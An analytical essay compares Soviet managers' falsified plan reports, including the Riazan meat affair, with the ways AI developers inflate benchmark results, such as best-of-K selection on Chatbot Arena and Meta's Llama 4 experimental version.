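Factories had the same problem on a smaller scale. A manager's percentage was his output divided by his plan, and either could change. A factory that produced 190 tons against a plan of 200 had fulfilled 95 percent. If its superiors cut the plan to 190 before the end of the quarter, it had fulfilled 100 percent without producing another ton. A revision could also lower the percentage. In 1937, the Dzerzhinsky works' quarterly plan rose by 30 percent halfway through the quarter. If the works had produced only what the first plan required, it would have dropped from 100 percent to 77 percent.

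Such adjustments were possible because so few of the ministries' plans were final. Markevich and Gregory found that the government approved the ministries' finance and investment plans but not their main output targets, and that ministries fought Gosplan to keep the drafts as general as possible. A ministry that reported full success could therefore have worked hard or pleaded successfully, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

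A reduced target could still be far too high. In 1932 the government cut its grain collection plan from 29.5 million tons to 18.1 million. The harvest was poor, and in some regions officials took everything, including seed and fodder. The state met the target with real grain, collecting about 18.5 million tons that year. But its seizures contributed to a famine that killed millions of people, and the collection figure did not include that harm.

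### What a missed plan cost the manager

The second claim in premise 2 is that failure brought heavy penalties. For a factory director, these began with the loss of a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of salary, a figure Harrison takes from Joseph Berliner's interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union.

The sharp cut-off matters as much as the size of the bonus. Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus a bonus of 300 for meeting the plan. He takes home 1,300 rubles at 100 percent of the plan but only 1,000 at 99 percent, while falling from 90 percent to 80 costs him no bonus at all. Managers who had almost met the plan were therefore the most tempted to adjust a figure.

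Others also stood to lose if a director missed his plan. His deputies and section heads shared in the gains from success, and his superiors needed good results from below to win promotion. The law treated the plan as binding, but this mainly made it more dangerous to lie about it. Harrison explains that a false report counted as deceiving the state, which was a crime. By contrast, a manager who admitted missing his plan could normally expect to lose money and perhaps his position.

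Targets could be met in some periods. The CIA paper followed nine important products from 1960 to 1979 and found that output missed the plan slightly more than 46 percent of the time. These are national totals, so they don't show how many managers lost their bonuses. But they suggest that premise 2 describes 1929 to 1932 much better than Soviet industry as a whole.

### Who sets targets for AI developers

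An AI developer faces several kinds of pressure, which people tend to lump together as "the race". Only some of them resemble a target for a benchmark score.

A rival's latest benchmark result is the closest thing an AI company has to a Soviet output quota. The result is public, and a company that releases a weaker model may lose customers. But the company can choose a different benchmark on which its model does better, compete on price, or release nothing for a month. A Soviet director had none of these options, but he could ask his superiors to lower his target, which a company can't ask of a rival.

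Investors expect growth, and a company can satisfy them with revenue even if its model doesn't top a benchmark table. High scores help attract money and customers, so developers face real but indirect pressure to achieve them. This pressure would support premise 2 only if an investor made funding depend on a score that the developer had little chance of reaching.

A launch date limits a developer's time but does not require a particular score. It can tempt the developer to publish the most flattering results available that day. Developers usually set their own launch dates and can therefore move them.

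Suppose a company calls off a model's release a few weeks beforehand because the model did badly on the company's own alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Such a decision would be evidence against a simple version of the precedent, because the developer would have acted on a bad result even though it ran the tests itself and was under commercial pressure to launch. But the tests would concern safety, so the decision would be weak evidence of how the company would treat a disappointing score in mathematics or programming. A company can also survive a short delay more easily than a Soviet director could survive repeated failure.

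### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's government has come close to setting a Soviet-style target for AI. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a "sovereign" AI model, one the country develops for itself. The aim was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government initially chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

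안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that each team that stays in for the third stage would get to use specialised computer chips worth about 40 billion won over six months. A team that falls behind loses computing power and may then find it harder to catch up, which makes the second claim in premise 2 plausible here.

However, the 95 percent goal did not decide which teams stayed. In August 2026 the science ministry scored four teams, with up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' judgements. Only 25 of the 40 benchmark points depended on an international index, and the other 15 came from a Korean agency's own evaluation. The teams averaged 22.5 benchmark points, and none got more than 30.

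The ministry eliminated the team with the highest score on the international index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for the start-up Motif Technologies, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Motif objected and asked the ministry to publish its detailed marks. The ministry defended its weighting and said that Motif's technology was excellent but its model was less useful in practice.

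In the ministry's totals, the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 points apart with experts and 5 points apart with users. A team with the full 4-point lead on benchmarks could lose as many as 7.4 points with experts and users and finish last, so a benchmark score alone could not secure its place. The ministry did not say which team received which scores, so outsiders can't check whether it judged Motif fairly.

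The contest led to a dispute over whether developers had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting to the benchmark.

Like the Soviet plan, the contest changed while the teams were working. 유 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?*, describes repeated changes to its structure and criteria, then a review in August of whether Korean firms should be competing against one another at all. In October the government announced a separate project, with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, to build a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the original contest will continue but shift towards models for particular industries. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy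 casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expected two finalists to be chosen in February 2027.

The 95 percent goal may have been too high for these teams, and the change of direction suggests that officials had come to doubt it. But the government responded to weak results by redesigning the programme and offering more money. Although Motif lost its subsidy, it kept its model and customers and remained free to complain in public.

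### A rival's score and a quota backed by law

Soviet planners set the 1929 productivity target at the number their calculations required, whereas a rival's honest score is a result that someone has reached. An AI developer may still be unable to match that score in the time it has, with the chips and staff it can afford. The first claim in premise 2 can therefore hold for a particular company and launch, but nobody can assume it holds for the whole industry. If the rival's score is itself inflated, other developers may be trying to match a result that no model has achieved, and their position then looks more like that of a Soviet director.

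The penalties for falling just short also differ. A director who met 99 percent of the plan lost a bonus of a known amount that 100 percent would have earned. A company whose model scores 79 when a rival's scores 80 loses the top place on one table, and its customers may not notice. But the loss can be as sudden as a forfeited bonus when the difference decides a large contract or a place in a contest like South Korea's. Defenders of the precedent therefore need to cite such cases, in which a developer stood to lose something definite by narrowly missing a score.

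## How Soviet managers falsified plan reports

The best proof that Soviet managers lied about meeting their targets is in court records and Communist Party files, which Harrison used to study false plan reports from 1943 to 1962. His 147 proven cases show clearly how managers falsified reports, but give a much less certain picture of how many did.

### Two collections of cases

The first collection of cases comes from a campaign against *pripiski* that the government began with a secret decree in July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics summarised 59 of them, usually in a few lines, in the monthly reports they had to send to Moscow. The smaller republics described about three-quarters of their cases. Russia held 121 of the trials but described only a quarter of them, and its officials probably chose the more serious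 or complicated ones.

The second collection comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party, which had to expel a member before a court could try him. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year and investigated about 1,000 itself. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 investigations of plan fraud. The investigators rejected 13 complaints and considered the other 88 proven. Many of their reports are several pages long, so they are the main source for how the frauds worked.

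The average fraud covered a shortfall of 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. At the party-case average, a manager who reported 1,000 tons had produced about 780. But only 10 of the trials and 29 of the party cases include enough detail to calculate a percentage, and the shortfalls range from under 1 percent of the plan to 70 percent. An earlier version of Harrison's study gives medians of 22 and 16 percent, so a few very large frauds raise the averages.

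Both averages describe only frauds that someone caught and that officials thought worth reporting to Moscow or investigating from there, so neither is an estimate for Soviet industry as a whole. They also cover plans of different lengths, and hiding a quarter of one month's plan is much less serious than hiding a quarter of a year's.

No systematic study covers the 1930s. Harrison mentions two investigations by the control commission, one in 1934 into a fishing trust in the Urals and Caspian region and one in 1937 into falsified analyses of pig iron at the Novotula metal works. Investigators in that decade already used the word *pripiski*, so the practice was familiar. Published figures are little help in measuring it. According to the Hoover Institution, in February 1933 the Politburo banned all other reports on the results of the First Five-Year Plan until the official one was out, and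 after that any other report needed Gosplan's permission.

The argument from precedent has a gap, because Soviet targets were least achievable between 1929 and 1932, but the detailed evidence of fraud starts in 1943. Managers may well have lied at least as much during the first five-year plan, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Methods, from the safest to the riskiest

Harrison classifies the party cases by how managers covered a shortfall. Methods that worked only if customers and officials kept quiet were riskier than those that needed no outside help.

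| Method | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (1 case) |
| Unfinished work reported as finished | 21 | 0% | 7% (12 cases) |
| Inferior goods and other simple frauds | 15 | 20% | 17% (4 cases) |
| Fictitious sales and double counting | 23 | 96% | 18% (9 cases) |
| Method unclear | 31 | 19% | 8% (4 cases) |

The numbers of cases add up to more than 88 because some managers used more than one method.

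The safest way to falsify a report was to use hidden reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan with undeclared machines, and a building-materials factory near Moscow did the same with undeclared workers. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land. Suppose such a farm grew 1,000 tons on 625 hectares but declared only 500 hectares. Its reported output would be accurate, but its reported yield would be 2 tons per hectare instead of 1.6. These cases came to light because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider complained.

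### Two weeks behind at tank factory no. 255

Reporting unfinished work as finished was more dangerous, because the customer had to sign for goods that had not arrived. Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk, did this for at least two months in 1943. On 31 August its director, Moroz, told Moscow that he had fulfilled the August plan, but the factory did not finish August's work until 15 September.

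That left half a month for September's plan, and on 30 September the factory still had 44 percent of it to do. The provincial party secretary responsible for the tank industry knew this, but told Moroz to catch up by 5 October instead of exposing him. On 2 October Moroz reported that he had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan. He actually reached the target on 15 October, and he reported no output for the first two weeks of that month.

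On 6 October the minister congratulated the factory and gave it third prize in a national contest. The workers were indignant when they heard, because they knew they hadn't earned the prize. According to Harrison's earlier version, Moroz then concealed the minister's message and the fact that the prize was for September. Harrison thinks the workers' grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

The factory did produce the goods that Moroz falsely reported as finished, but late. Between 15 September and 15 October it produced exactly one month's planned output. If it had stayed two weeks behind until December, its annual reports would have overstated output by 44 percent of a month's plan, or less than 4 percent of a year's. The army would still have lacked equipment that officials in Moscow believed it had.

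This kind of fraud may also have misled outsiders about Soviet work habits. Factories were known for "storming", a rush to complete the plan in the last days of each month. Harrison points out that false reports of unfinished work would produce the same pattern in the figures. He leaves open whether storming really happened or managers invented it as a cover.

### Apartment blocks without roofs

Some managers did not expect to make up the shortfall and passed off bad or incomplete goods as finished ones. At a brick factory near Moscow that used prison labour, the director counted 345,500 bricks towards the December 1951 plan before anyone had sorted them or checked their quality. Some turned out to be substandard, but the factory had already received its bonuses.

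The worst example comes from housing, again in Cheliabinsk. In July 1957 the Soviet government promised to end the country's housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and cities came under pressure to show quick results. In the last days of December 1960, Cheliabinsk's party and government leaders illegally accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished. The blocks had 50,000 square metres of space but lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating. Some had no roofs, and others had no window glass, sinks or toilets.

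The city did this every year from 1958 to 1960, recording more than half of each year's housing as finished in December. Repairs to the new housing from 1958 cost 16 million rubles, and repairs to the housing from 1959 cost another 11 million. Four of six new kindergartens and a new boarding school either closed or never opened. In 1959 the city government also illegally cut its own building plan, failed to complete even the smaller plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for meeting it.

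Harrison classes this as simple fraud, which differs from late delivery in that nobody intends to finish the goods. The repair bills suggest that the city eventually finished some of the flats, so the distinction is not sharp. Families given flats without heating in a Urals winter would have noticed that the work was unfinished. Residents protested and the press took up their complaints, but the provincial party defended the officials responsible.

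The Hoover Institution describes a factory project in the province of Penza that was far behind schedule in the late 1950s. Local officials told Moscow that the factory was complete and in production, and they sent in output figures for more than a year, although the building was not close to completion.

### Potatoes and butter on paper

The riskiest methods were recording sales of goods that did not exist and selling the same goods to the state twice. Officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine recorded sales of nonexistent potatoes in 1960. That November the Ukrainian government was 147,000 tons short of its potato plan, so it allowed farms to meet their quotas with certificates for potatoes they would store and deliver in the spring.

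The Ovruch officials issued certificates for 2,000 tons of potatoes. The state buying office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so under the terms of the deal they bought back the missing 2,000 tons at the shop price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their plan and the buying office had bought and sold 2,000 tons, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine never got the potatoes.

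Double counting required real goods, but fewer than were reported. In December 1958 the Krasnyi Kholm district, north of Moscow, was about to miss its plan for 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local leaders told 12 farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy butter and other dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these products to the state as their own. They lost money on every kilogram and brought in only 1.5 tons, about 4 percent of the plan.

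In 1960 two Leningrad breweries inflated their results by selling malt to each other. Red Bavaria bought 1.7 million rubles' worth from Stepan Razin, then sold a similar quantity back for a similar sum, and each brewery counted its sale towards the plan. The sales added only 1 or 2 percent to their quarterly results, just enough to take both past 100 percent of the plan.

In most false reports, managers claimed to have only just fulfilled the plan, even though they could earn generous rewards for exceeding it. In the 16 party cases where investigators recorded the claim, the lowest was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent.

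Some managers falsified reports for reasons other than meeting targets. Harrison describes some who invented output to hide theft, and others whose factories were in such chaos that they could do nothing without breaking rules. In one case from the late 1940s, a gang had effectively taken over a factory and was stripping its assets, using false plan reports as cover. Such cases are not evidence of what quotas do to otherwise honest managers.

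### The Riazan meat affair

The best-known Soviet reporting fraud took place in Riazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow with about 1.5 million people. In the late 1950s Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling output, and he chose Riazan to lead the way. Its party leader, Aleksei Larionov, was an ally, and the province had officially tripled its milk yields in five years.

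Much of the milk that Riazan reported did not exist either. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) found several local officials who dated this cheating to the mid-1950s. If they were right, the false milk reports helped Riazan get its impossible meat target, though nobody has measured the effect.

Riazan reported 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 its party conference publicly pledged 75,000 tons. Larionov telephoned Khrushchev to tell him, and three days later a senior official arrived from Moscow and asked Larionov, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, to double the figure. Larionov announced a pledge of 150,000 tons on 3 January, and *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, soon put it on the front page. In February Khrushchev visited the province and praised it.

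By 1 October 1959 Riazan was still 25,000 tons of meat short of the second of its three "plans", but another 26,300 tons appeared in the next ten days. Larionov's officials knew the province didn't have enough cattle for the third plan, but he told them they had given their word. He set up a "meat commission" whose members rang district party leaders late at night and demanded hundreds of tons by morning. At one meeting he asked the district leaders in turn whether they would deliver, and each said yes, though one later recalled that nobody had asked how they would do it.

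On 16 December Riazan announced that it had reached 150,000 tons. The figures that investigators assembled a year later show how it got there.

| Part of the reported total | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the province had really produced | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought at markets and shops, often in other provinces | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted in 1959 for delivery later | 31,200 |
| Sales on false receipts, with no new meat | 16,800 |

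These add up to 147,500 tons, close to the reported total. The purchases cost 237 million rubles and added nothing to the country's food supply, but Gorlizki notes that they were formally legal. The delayed cattle came under an August 1959 rule that let farms weigh underfed animals, count them towards the plan and keep them to fatten. Riazan was first allowed 10,000 tons and ended up with three times that. Officials counted some of the animals twice and invented others. For the false receipts, shops and cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which handed it in again as new.

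The investigators estimated that false receipts made up about a fifth of the inflation. Gorlizki thinks that estimate is too low, and some of the delayed cattle were also imaginary. But nearly half of the excess was real meat that officials had bought lawfully and then presented as the province's own achievement. Even in this notorious fraud, much of the inflation came from stretching the rules, the milder practice that critics of AI benchmarks usually describe.

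Riazan had also beaten its ordinary plan by 18 percent, truly producing 60,000 tons against the 51,000 it legally owed, although some of that came from slaughtering animals it needed for breeding. But Larionov could not honestly meet the public promise, which was three times the size of the plan.

He nevertheless pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. By October the province's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million, and on many of them people had stopped coming to work because the farms couldn't pay them. In April a procurement official named Evtiukhin had written to Khrushchev about village shops that were buying and selling meat on paper, and asked where the meat was. Local leaders forced him to back down, but by midsummer there were too many leaks to suppress.

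Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal. (Harrison places the suicide after the scandal became public in January 1961, but Gorlizki's date comes from a more detailed account.) In December the leadership told provincial party secretaries that Riazan had fulfilled two plans, or 102,000 tons, but this corrected figure was also false. A week earlier, a member of the party's top body had told colleagues that the true figure was 60,000 tons and that Riazan had not fulfilled a second plan, let alone a third.

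Public pledges did not lead to the same amount of fraud everywhere. The province of Kirov competed with Riazan for the title of national meat champion, and its leader later raised its pledge for 1960 to 180,000 tons. Kirov also bought a great deal of meat, about 37,000 of the 97,000 tons it delivered in 1959. But it counted only 3,100 tons of delayed cattle and recorded less than 1,000 tons on false receipts. According to Gorlizki, Kirov falsified less because its leader sacked officials so often that few would risk lying for him, whereas Larionov protected those who did. Two provinces are too few to prove this, but the comparison shows that pressure alone did not determine how much officials falsified. Kometchikov's *Тульское «рязанское дело»* describes an affair similar to Riazan's in neighbouring Tula in 1959 and 1960.

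All of this happened in agriculture, as did the largest frauds in Harrison's data. Of the 23 party cases of fictitious sales and double counting, 22 involved farms, and these cases had the highest average loss, 2.3 million rubles. Simple frauds hid almost as large a share of the plan, but that figure comes from only four cases. Local party leaders had their own reputations to protect when a harvest failed, so they often organised the fraud themselves. Factories with output quotas, which people usually have in mind when they compare Soviet planning with AI benchmarks, more often counted next month's output in the current month's report.

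### What emigrants remembered

Before the archives opened, Western researchers relied heavily on interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union. These emigrants mostly agreed that small falsifications were common and large ones rare. Berliner's informants in the 1950s called inventing a figure "a great crime", but said that managers often counted output from the next month in the current month's report. In the 1980s Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson heard much the same from former statistical officials. Apart from the accountants, nearly everyone Susan Linz interviewed knew about false reports, but the amounts they described were marginal.

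The archives record larger falsifications than the witnesses described. In 26 of the 29 party cases with a known percentage, the manager falsified at least 4 percent of the plan. The two sources differ because the witnesses were describing everyday practice, while the control commission's files contain the cases that complainants and investigators thought serious enough to pursue.

Both kinds of evidence have limits. The Soviet authorities let only fairly junior staff emigrate, and many of them knew about fraud second-hand. They might never have heard of a scheme that a provincial party leader arranged. The archives prove that large frauds happened, some of them lasting months, but they can't show that such frauds were common.

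### Estimating the fraud that nobody reported

The two collections point to fewer than 250 cases in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison argues that these were a small fraction of the total. He cites a review of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser offences, such as leaving out inconvenient results. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, they would have committed about 17 minor frauds for every major one.

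The files show nothing like this. Harrison suggests treating only the smallest 5 percent of party cases as minor, which puts the dividing line at about 1.6 percent of the plan. Out of 100 reported frauds, 95 would then be major and five minor. If a third of all major frauds came to light, there must have been 285 of them, and 17 times as many minor ones, or 4,845. Only five of those reached the files, which is about one in a thousand. In general terms:

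share of minor frauds reported = *r* × *p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))

Here *r* is the share of major frauds that were discovered (1/3), *p* is the share of minor frauds among reported cases (1/20), and *q* is the share of minor frauds among all frauds (17/18).

The weakest part of this calculation is the ratio of 17 to one, because it comes from what scientists admitted in surveys, and Soviet directors faced different temptations and penalties. The share of major frauds that were discovered, one third, is also a guess. If it was a tenth, only about one minor fraud in 3,200 reached the files.

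The calculation also can't distinguish frauds that nobody noticed from frauds that were caught but never reported to Moscow. Harrison believes local party committees settled nearly all cases themselves. If a committee reprimanded a manager for adding 1 percent to his reported output, the case would be missing from the commission's files.

Taken literally, the result is also smaller than the image of an iceberg suggests. The example gives about 5,100 frauds over 20 years, or about 250 a year. Even if there were only 20,000 enterprises, little more than 1 percent of them would have cheated in any one year, whereas the emigrants described cheating as close to universal. If they were right, either far fewer than a third of the major frauds were discovered, or there were many more than 17 minor frauds for each major one.

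Harrison looks for a second sign of hidden fraud in the number of people involved. Conspirators needed enough partners to vouch for one another, but not so many that one was likely to talk. If groups of three to five were best at staying hidden, they should be scarce among the cases that came to light. He counts 37 trials with one or two defendants, six with three to five, and five with more. But these cover only 48 of the 59 trials, so groups of three to five may be less scarce than they appear. They were common among the party cases, where they made up 34 of 86.

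Neither method estimates how much output was fictitious, which depends on the size of the frauds as well as their number. Suppose all enterprises are the same size and a tenth of them falsify their reports. If each adds 1 percent to its output, the national total is 0.1 percent too high. If each adds 25 percent, like the average fraud in the trials, the total is 2.5 percent too high.

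## How AI benchmark results get inflated

A published AI score can overstate the performance users get for at least five reasons, only one of which requires the developer to invent a result. One reason is best-of-*K* selection, in which a developer tests *K* versions or setups and publishes only the highest score. Another is contamination, in which the model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them.

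| Practice | What is true about the score | Must anyone intend to mislead? | Closest Soviet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable test setup | The model achieved it under those conditions | No | Hidden reserves |
| Best-of-K selection | One version achieved it, partly by luck | No, but someone chooses what to publish | None |
| Tested version differs from the released one | A different model achieved it | No, but someone knows about the difference | Inferior goods counted as good ones |
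| Contamination | The model gave those answers, some from memory | No | Shop butter sold to the state as a farm's own |
| Invented result | Nothing | Yes | Sales of nonexistent potatoes |

The Soviet comparisons are loose. The Uzbek cotton farm with undeclared land reported its harvest correctly and overstated only its yield per hectare, much as a developer might publish a true score but omit the huge computing budget behind it. Best-of-K selection has no Soviet equivalent because a factory could not repeat a month's production ten times and report the best result. The farms that bought butter in shops were cheating deliberately, whereas a developer can contaminate a model by accident.

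Of the ways to inflate a benchmark result, only inventing a score is a lie about a quantity, as *pripiski* were. Branford and Kraft, who are severe critics of AI benchmarks, concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove. Their main examples of gaming are Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark, but nobody has shown in either case that the developer published a score no model had achieved.

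### Favourable test setups

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much a developer can raise a benchmark score just by rewording the instructions. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so a computer can sort or search the texts by meaning. They had other AI models write roughly 40 sensible instructions for each of 11 tasks, then tested six embedding models with every instruction.

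With the standard instructions, the model bge-large came fifth out of six. It rose to third when it used its best instruction for each task and its rivals kept the standard ones. When the researchers gave one model its best instructions and the other five their worst, any of the six could come first. Developers can't do that on a public leaderboard, where they control only their own model's instructions, but someone writing a sales brochure could.

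Most of the models had published scores above the middle of the range the researchers found. This doesn't prove that their developers meant to mislead anyone. A team that tries several instructions while building a model will naturally keep the one that works best, and may report that result without thinking about the others. Some published scores were too low, including those of three related models on a test of tweet sentiment.

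The effect of wording and formatting on accuracy varies greatly between tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings. But it also cites an experiment in which formatting alone changed the accuracy of identical models by up to 76 percentage points.

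An agent's score also depends on the software that runs it and gives it tools. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. The published margins of error did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Once he allowed for the choice of software, they overlapped for all 16. A developer that announces a narrow lead on such a test may only have found better software for its model.

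Sometimes the higher score is the more accurate one. Soofi S, a German language model, first scored 9.8 percent on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The test software had been cutting off answers at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), often before the model reached its conclusion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 79.4 percent after its developers removed the blank-line cutoff and raised the token limit to 4,096. They retested the other models in the same way, and one with the same architecture rose from 5.6 to 64.0 percent. The original settings were wrong, although changing settings after a bad result can look like manipulation.

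### Meta's 27 private versions

The best-documented case of developers testing many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website also known as LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

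*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site in early 2025 to find out which developers had unreleased models taking part. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models, and then learning that some developers were testing several versions in private.

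The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The site did not require developers to publish the results of private tests, so a company could test many versions and reveal only one.

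Messing writes that Meta published only the highest-scoring of its 27 private versions. Singh and colleagues could not establish this, because they never saw those versions' final scores. They showed that Meta had the opportunity to select from many versions, and ran their own experiment to see what effect such selection could have.

In March 2025, researchers working on the paper "The Leaderboard Illusion" entered two copies of a small Cohere model in Chatbot Arena without telling the site's operators that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

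LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The 17-point difference between them was entirely due to chance, and a developer allowed to keep the better score would still have benefited from it.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because LMArena had ignored the possibility of a company testing dozens of versions and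 releasing whichever scored highest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether developers could train their models to please Arena voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from Arena-style requests. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn this style of question, but it doesn't show how much such training raised any company's Arena rating.

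### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests *K* equally good versions, and each score is the true quality plus random noise. If the developer publishes only the highest, the expected inflation is

E[max(*Z*₁, ..., *Z*ₖ)] × *σ*

Each *Z* is an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. E[max(...)] is the average value of the largest draw, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score.

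| Versions tested (*K*) | Expected inflation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A standard approximation puts the expected maximum of *K* draws at the point on the bell curve with a share of (*K* − 0.375) / (*K* + 0.25) of all draws below it. For 27 versions, that share is 26.625 / 27.25, or 97.7 percent, which puts the expected maximum two standard deviations above the mean. Most of this gain comes from the first ten versions, which add about one and a half standard deviations. The next 17 add less than half of one more.

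Converting this into rating points requires an estimate of the noise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues simulated the effect using a spread of scores that LMArena called arbitrary, which was its strongest objection to the paper. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. By the formula, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

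LMArena estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Messing made his own estimate by repeatedly drawing samples from 4,676 real Arena contests. He also calculated what would happen if AI judges replaced the human voters, as they do on many other benchmarks. These are his estimates for 27 versions:

| Who judges the answers | Gain with about 163 votes per model (points) | Gain with 3,464 votes per model (points) |
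|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one instruction | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five instructions each | 32 | 7 |

Messing's discussion gives 56 points as the inflation of Arena ratings, but that figure is for a single AI judge and a small number of votes. His 10-point estimate is the best one for Chatbot Arena because it uses a larger number of votes, typical of a model when it first appears on the live leaderboard. It implies a standard deviation of 5, almost the same as LMArena's. A model with a 10-point advantage should win only about 51.4 percent of the decided votes, though that may be enough to take first place from a close rival.

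LMArena also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the winning version collects another 3,464 votes after its release, half of its votes will be new and the expected inflation will fall from 10 points to about 5. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But many people read the ranking on launch day, when the inflation is greatest.

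More data helps much less with a single AI judge. If the judge scores one version higher for its long introductions, it will probably still do so after thousands more comparisons. This is why the gain in Messing's table falls only from 56 to 41 points with one judge, and why using several judges with different biases reduces it so much.

These figures assume that the versions are equally good. If they differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because choosing the highest score also tends to choose a better model. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for noise and 10 points for the versions' true quality. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 22 points above the average version. About 18 of those points will reflect better quality, and the rest will be luck. LMArena is therefore right that private testing can help developers find their best model.

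Customers benefit only if the developer releases the winning version. Even then, the version Arena voters like best may not be the best at writing code or summarising contracts.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, including Maverick. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, said an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to fifth under a setting that tries to remove the effects of length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

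Outside testers soon noticed that the experimental version was not the one Meta had released. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled the version experimental, and that LMArena did not forbid customised models. But readers could not tell from the label that the result belonged to a model they couldn't download.

LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In reply, a Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

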